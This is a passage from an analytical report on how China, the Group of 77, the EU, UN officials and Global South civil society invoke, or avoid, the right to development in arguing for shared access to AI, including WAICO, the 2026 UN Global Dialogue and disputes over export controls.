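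In September 2024 China followed with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. A broader plan came in July 2025. Its English text, the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". In Chinese diplomacy "public good" usually means something a major power supplies to the rest of the world. Economists use the term for something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish, and advanced chips meet neither condition. In November 2025 China also submitted the 2023 Initiative again, to a UN commission on science and technology, as the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

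The July 2025 conference also produced the proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, 38 countries had signed, and China had become the first member to approve the agreement (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

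WAICO stands outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, whereas the 2023 Initiative had backed talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. Its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. WAICO seems to ask little of its members. Its priorities are capacity-building, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and support for the UN's role, according to a state television report carried by 海口网 in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). According to the same report, joining will not affect governments' cooperation with others or place unnecessary constraints on their AI development. These terms are attractive to governments that dislike outside direction, but they give poor members no evident power to make rich members provide anything beyond a forum.

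Xi opened the conference the next day. In the published speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he traces WAICO back to the 2023 Initiative and urges help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". That phrase recalls the white paper's history of colonial poverty, but he does not mention the right to development itself.

### Naming the right

The Chinese diplomat Sun Lei raised the right to development in two statements in New York in autumn 2026. On 23 September, at the General Assembly's anniversary meeting, he called for joint efforts on AI, climate change and public health, and for progress on a convention on the right to development. Zhang reported that he also opposed unilateral sanctions and "additional tariffs". AI was one item in his list, and he described it as a challenge rather than as something owed.

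On 30 October, at an event that China organised with the Non-Aligned Movement and the UN human rights office, Sun tied the right to development more closely to AI and to China's complaint about sanctions. His four proposals for advancing the right included faster technology transfer and knowledge sharing to close the digital and AI divides. In the same speech, according to Xinhua, he rejected unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying one country's laws to conduct abroad. He still did not say which state must transfer which technology. The UN officials at the event emphasised other issues. Claudia Fuentes Julio, the assistant secretary-general for human rights, spoke of debt and of sharing the benefits of development fairly, according to China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026).

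On 16 September, during the Human Rights Council's session in Geneva, China held an event called "AI Empowering Human Rights Development". The title refers to the development of human rights (人权发展) and is easily misread as referring to the right to development (发展权). Almost a hundred people came, including diplomats from Australia, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, according to the Xinhua reporter 王 (2026), in *综述丨中方举办“人工智能赋能人权发展”主题边会*. Wang Nian, a counsellor at China's mission, said that China wanted AI to empower disabled people, the elderly, women and children, and mentioned a series of joint statements on AI and human rights that China had presented to the Council.

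Individuals are the beneficiaries here, contrary to what the 2023 Initiative might suggest, but they appear mostly as users of services. Xinhua's *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva* (2026) reports that one Beijing speaker took "the right to be heard" as his theme. His examples were AI that helps people who stutter or have Alzheimer's disease to communicate, and the city's multilingual public service platform. These are real benefits, and someone who can't speak clearly may value them more than any resolution. But they are not what the Declaration means by free and meaningful participation, which includes being heard when one disagrees with the policy.

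### Whose interests the argument serves

On a generous reading, China is making a sincere claim on behalf of poorer countries. It has supported the right to development for decades, and its demands on technology transfer match those of many developing countries. In *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024), the Chinese scholar Zhang Dongdong contrasts a Chinese view of AI governance built on common development with a Western one that puts the West's own development first and seeks absolute security.

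Several contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentaries on the 2026 conference, doubt that China's motives are so simple. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks WAICO is a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI systems, and that open-source models are a chance to make countries there dependent on them. She also thinks the offer is better than most, because many countries can't afford American frontier models and are wary of rules they had no part in writing. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that China's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained. She doubts that its respect for other cultures would extend to Taiwan's project to build a language model on its own data. The assurance that WAICO members may work with anyone they like comes closest to an official reply. It addresses the charge of exclusivity better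 than that of dependency, since a country may be free to leave a supplier but find leaving too expensive.

But China's self-interest doesn't make the claim false. A poor country can gain from an argument China makes for its own reasons, if both want the same thing.

American export controls, which began in October 2022, restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States tightened them on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the 2023 Initiative. The Initiative would have taken more than a day to write, so the timing is weak evidence that it was a response, but its clauses on coercive measures and supply chains closely match China's grievance about the controls. So does Xi's 2026 appeal to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) identifies as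 a longstanding Chinese complaint. The Chinese government's submission on the Global Digital Compact, *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*, likewise opposed the misuse of security to suppress other countries' legitimate technological development.

Kriebitz and colleagues accept that trade restrictions can obstruct human rights, so the argument is more than a pretext. Other countries have had a stake in it too, because in January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. It withdrew the rule in May. For the poorest states, however, a lack of money and electricity is the more immediate barrier. Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), in *分化的南方*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, treat computing power and chips as deciding who can enter the field, and describe a Global South divided by capacity. Ending export controls would mainly help countries that can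 afford a large cluster, above all China.

The United States answers that its controls keep advanced computing from the Chinese military. China can hardly reject that kind of reason in principle, because it gives similar ones for its own controls. It has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since August 2023 and of several rare earths since April 2025, and has said that these measures protect national security and target no particular country. The word "maliciously" in the Chinese text lets Beijing judge its own restrictions legitimate and a rival's malicious, so the text does little to constrain China.

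Another suspicion is that the argument ranks development above civil and political rights. Ted Piccone of the Brookings Institution argued in 2018 that China was using the UN to strengthen sovereignty and non-interference at the expense of established human rights norms. The white paper's description of development as a "precondition" supports his view, as does Sun's remark on 30 October that without development "there would be no human rights to speak of". That remark is consistent with Sun's call for equal importance among rights if he meant only that destitute people cannot enjoy theirs, but not if he meant that a government may postpone free speech until the country has finished developing. The white paper describes China's development as continuing without end and does not specify when the precondition is met.

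The AI texts are weaker evidence for this suspicion. China joined the consensus on the American-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which asks states to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The 2023 Initiative calls for privacy and non-discrimination. It mostly leaves out civil and political rights rather than ranking them below development, though the effect may be much the same for a citizen with a complaint.

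Of the three readings, the idea that China uses the right to argue against export controls best fits the wording of the AI documents, and the idea that it uses the right to rank some rights above others best fits the human rights documents. Whether China is sincere is easier to judge from what it has supplied than from the wording.

### Promises and delivery

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the most substantial benefit that poorer countries have received from China's AI industry. A university can adapt such a model to its own languages, and the developer cannot take back a copy already downloaded. This makes the model more valuable than a free online service, though the university still has to find the chips and electricity to run it. Companies release these models for commercial reasons, and neither the 2023 Initiative nor WAICO requires them to do so.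 Schaefer notes that rising training costs and safety concerns are pushing Chinese firms towards closed models, though she took Xi's speech as a sign that the government isn't ready to give up on openness. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models. Such restrictions would resemble those that China accuses the United States of imposing on it.

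The training offer is modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years, which is seven or eight people a year from each country if the places are spread evenly over about 130 countries. He also promised AI application centres with six regional and multilateral groupings, including the African Union and ASEAN, and the use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries. Flood and storm warnings save lives, but MAZU gives countries access to a finished system, and it is less clear how far the centres will help countries build systems of their own.

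Sun said in October that China's Global Development Initiative, a general development programme begun in 2021, had mobilised more than $23 billion and supported over 1,800 projects in more than 120 countries. These are China's own figures, and they cover development of every kind, so they don't show how much went to AI. Money "mobilised" may also not have been spent. Xi gave no budget for the AI pledges in his speech. In November the Foreign Ministry still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation, so there is no record of delivery to judge.

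China's offers place few obligations on recipients or on China. Under the 2023 Initiative, suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and the Chinese text adds that they should accept those countries' jurisdiction, a safeguard missing from the English. Xi set no political conditions on his offers. He also gave countries that receive no training places or weather system no ground for complaint, because he presented the offers as a donor would, as "international public goods" from "a responsible major country". If the right to development did oblige states with advanced AI to share it, China would have a greater obligation than almost any other country, but no Chinese statement on AI and the right has yet accepted such an obligation.

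## How other governments and civil society argue for sharing AI's gains

On 6 and 7 July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Poorer countries' share of AI was one of the main subjects. The phrase "right to development" does not appear in the largest groups' statements, which suggests that it is probably not used much in AI debates outside Chinese diplomacy.

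### Human rights without development, and development without human rights

Legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the governments' statements in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Türkiye, Japan and a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building also didn't mention human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments disagree about whether the world needs a human rights-based approach to AI.

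The finding is accurate, but the division is not clear-cut. Uruguay spoke about human rights on its own behalf, but it also delivered the statement of the Group of 77 (2026) that omitted them. The Group of 77's statement of 13 May 2026, for a preparatory session on human rights, ended with a commitment to AI that "respects human rights". Several developing countries also raised human rights for themselves in Geneva, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows. The prime minister of Eswatini said that algorithms must adhere to human rights, and the vice-president of El Salvador asked that human rights be respected.

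Neither the Group of 77 nor the EU invoked the right to development. The Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" but did not present development as a right. The EU's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), centred on human rights law and called for AI's benefits to serve all of humanity, but did not base that call on human rights law. The 1986 Declaration joins development and human rights, and each group emphasised the part it preferred. Even China's ambassador, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), spoke only of countries' right to choose AI products without having to take sides.

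Zambia came closest to claiming a right to AI. Speaking for the Group of Friends, which it launched with China in 2024, it said that all countries have "the equal right to design, develop, deploy, and use AI". This expands a phrase in China's 2023 Initiative, which also assigns the right to states. Zambia also urged governments not to take unilateral economic measures that breach international law. The Initiative's wording has therefore spread further in AI diplomacy than the Declaration's, but because China helped found the group, Zambia's statement is weak evidence that other governments arrived at that wording independently.

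### Access as a promise

Ayalew and his co-authors found one recurring theme in the statements: universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access. They think this theme could lead to commitments because it fits the UN's existing work on development.

Governments had already agreed on much of this in General Assembly resolution 78/265, which the United States drafted and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Member states resolved to close AI divides between and within countries. They called on all states, and invited companies and others, to help developing countries gain equitable access to AI's benefits, but did not specify an amount of money. The resolution says states should refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it uses human rights only to limit how people use AI, not as a reason to help developing countries.

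A promise of this kind depends on the goodwill of whoever makes it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was objecting to global governance rather than to assistance, but a country that had hoped for American help through the UN could only express disappointment, because the resolution gave it no right to that help.

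The New Delhi Declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, is also a promise. Eighty-six countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to The National's editorial *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). That two rivals endorsed the same text suggests that it requires little of either. The editorial says the declaration is premised on sharing AI equitably across humanity, and calls it a decisive step. But the editorial's best examples of sharing are business partnerships, including a supercomputer project in India that involves an Emirati technology group and university, an American chip company and an Indian state research centre. Such partnerships can give a country real capability, but they favour countries with money or a large market to offer.

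UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Geneva that he planned to recommend a Global Fund for AI to the General Assembly, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 states had also nominated centres for a UN-supported network that would share training and expertise. The Group of 77 supports new financing for capacity-building but describes the options as "voluntary", so rich states would not have to contribute.

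### Capacity, data and a seat at the table

The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, wants more than access to AI. It said in July that the next divide would increasingly concern "the capacity to shape technology", meaning the ability to develop it, govern it and adapt it to local needs. The Group asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation and to support institutions as well as training courses. It also asked for voluntary financing to start operating, for the Dialogue to connect countries with partners and expertise, and for UN bodies to coordinate their work. It addressed these requests to the international community as a whole and argued that closing the divide was in everyone's interest.

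The Group of 77's earlier statements were more pointed than its July one. In January, its 2026 statement to the first consultations called for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries", which at least indicates who should provide it. On 8 May, the Group of 77 (2026) warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide, and five days later it asked for transfer on "concessional and preferential terms". The July statement still mentions technology transfer but omits the terms, the direction and the complaint about restrictions. The Group may have wanted a text that no rich country would dispute, or it may have shortened the statement to fit its speaking time.

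The South Centre asked for more in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It supported the Global Fund but also said that technology transfer "should be mandated" and that governments should treat AI training data as a sovereign resource. Developing countries would then control how others mine their national data and would benefit from its use. This is closer to a property claim than to a right or a promise, since whoever uses the resource would owe something to its owner. Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, said that African countries would refuse the exploitation of their data, just as they had refused to cede their natural resources.

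The comparison between data and natural resources has a basis in Article 1 of the 1986 Declaration, which affirms peoples' sovereignty over their natural wealth, although neither speaker cited the article. But, as with many resource claims, a government that controls a people's data may keep the proceeds.

The South Centre has argued from rights before. It sent a submission on AI to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development in 2025, and its *Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), written in April, said that the enjoyment of all human rights must be part of AI governance. By July it was speaking only of development, benefit-sharing and an equal voice. The change came so quickly that the South Centre seems to have adapted its language to the occasion rather than changed its position.

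The BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China, focused on who makes decisions about AI. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, they called on UN members to promote the Global South's inclusion in those decisions, according to Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South*. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, argued on grounds of fairness that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries". Their complaint is well founded, since a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the AI governance initiatives it sampled outside the UN, while seven countries, all in the Global North, belonged to every one.

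### Digital justice

Southern campaigners argue that poorer countries already contribute to AI, contrary to the assumption that they have been left out. On 3 July the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement, which the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026) published in full. The two groups represent 45 and 26 civil society organisations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They say the South supplies the industry with minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour, and gets neither power nor benefit in return. On this view, companies and rich countries would owe a share of the gains because of what they take, much as Kenya owed the Endorois.

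The two coalitions ask states to apply common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law, and to fund AI infrastructure led by communities in the global South. They also want a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations and a public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory jointly funded by many states. Researchers from developing countries could use the facility, which would help the university that could not get chips for its crop-disease model.

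The campaigners call their aim "rights-based development", meaning that governments should respect human rights while pursuing development. This differs from the right to development, which entitles people to development itself. The campaigners base their demands for money and computing power mainly on justice.

In their statement, the groups blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", which they say control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, so they do not treat China as part of the wronged South. However, Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the think-tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones only about 6 per cent. These figures probably understate China's reach because they leave out Chinese models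 that people download and run themselves.

The coalitions are gentler with Southern governments. They want a global moratorium on both the sale and the use of remote biometric recognition, social scoring and spyware, and they object to discrimination by AI in public services. Both points apply to many Southern governments, but the coalitions name none of them in their statement. They also ask for "development sovereignty" over data flows, which would give those governments more power unless the statement's proposed protections for communities and personal data were adopted too.

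After the Dialogue, the two coalitions were blunter. With three others, they wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which asks governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one", nearly a direct reply to the Group of 77. They also want states to account for their AI policies in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. Access Now's *Oral statement Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that people need "agency" as well as access. For example, a government could give every citizen a chatbot without giving them any say in how the police use facial recognition.

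The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging. These include the need for investment, cooperation and capacity to close AI divides, and respect for human rights, especially the protection of children. The co-chairs listed these separately and did not suggest that people have a right to the capacity.

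### Two meetings in September

Guterres raised AI at the General Assembly's meeting on 23 September 2026 to mark the Declaration's fortieth anniversary. He said that AI could greatly improve lives but could also drive exclusion and division, allAfrica reports. He also said that the Declaration "unequivocally establishes development as a right", and named the Sustainable Development Goals as the way to realise it. Those goals are targets that governments set for themselves, so they suit a promise better than a right. *Forty Years of the ‘Right to Development’* (Bafana, 2026) describes leaders' warnings that the most vulnerable had been left behind and that the right had delivered less than promised. Guterres listed AI among the new tests for development, alongside debt and the climate crisis, but he did not say that the right entitles anyone to AI.

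The same week, the Security Council held a session on AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told it that developing countries must be more than "mere users" of technology that others design, and objected to their being given standards they had not adequately helped to write. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, reports her remarks along with calls from leaders in Africa, Asia and Latin America for a greater role in making the rules. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier. Even so, none of the speakers quoted in the story relies on the right to development.

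The size of the gains is uncertain. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI would add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the same period. If the lower figure is more accurate, exclusion from AI is a much smaller obstacle to development than many of the speakers imply.

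### Why a government might avoid the language of rights

Governments do not explain in these statements why they leave the right out. Ayalew and his co-authors give a reason for talking about access, that it may produce commitments, but this does not show why the Group of 77 omitted human rights. The possible motives are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation for avoiding the phrase "right to development" is that it would lose votes. Governments that vote against resolutions on the right have joined the consensus on AI cooperation resolutions drafted by the United States and by China. A diplomat who wants a fund for computing power has good reason not to tie it to a phrase that the likeliest donors reject. The phrase would also cause difficulty inside the Group of 77, because Chile, a member, abstained when the right came to a vote in 2024.

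Some governments may also avoid rights language because they fear scrutiny at home. A government that calls AI a human rights matter invites questions about its own surveillance, and the civil society coalitions have already proposed a forum for asking them. The Group of 77's repeated insistence on national sovereignty and "policy space" fits this explanation. But Eswatini, which bars political parties from contesting elections, and El Salvador, which suspended several constitutional rights in 2022 to fight gangs, both spoke of human rights in Geneva. Evidently a government can use general rights language without expecting much trouble.

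The agenda may explain more than either motive. The organisers put AI divides and human rights into separate thematic clusters, and the Group of 77 mentioned human rights when preparing for the human rights cluster. Technology officials and human rights officials also tend to attend different meetings and reuse language from their own earlier texts.

Whatever the reason, the choice hurts citizens more than their government. The government gives up the claim that it is owed help, but it has never been able to enforce that claim and may get more from a voluntary fund. Citizens lose a standard they could hold the government to. If the Global Fund paid for a national computing cluster and the ministry reserved it for the security services, the university's researchers could object on the basis of the Declaration, but not on the basis of a statement about capacity-building.
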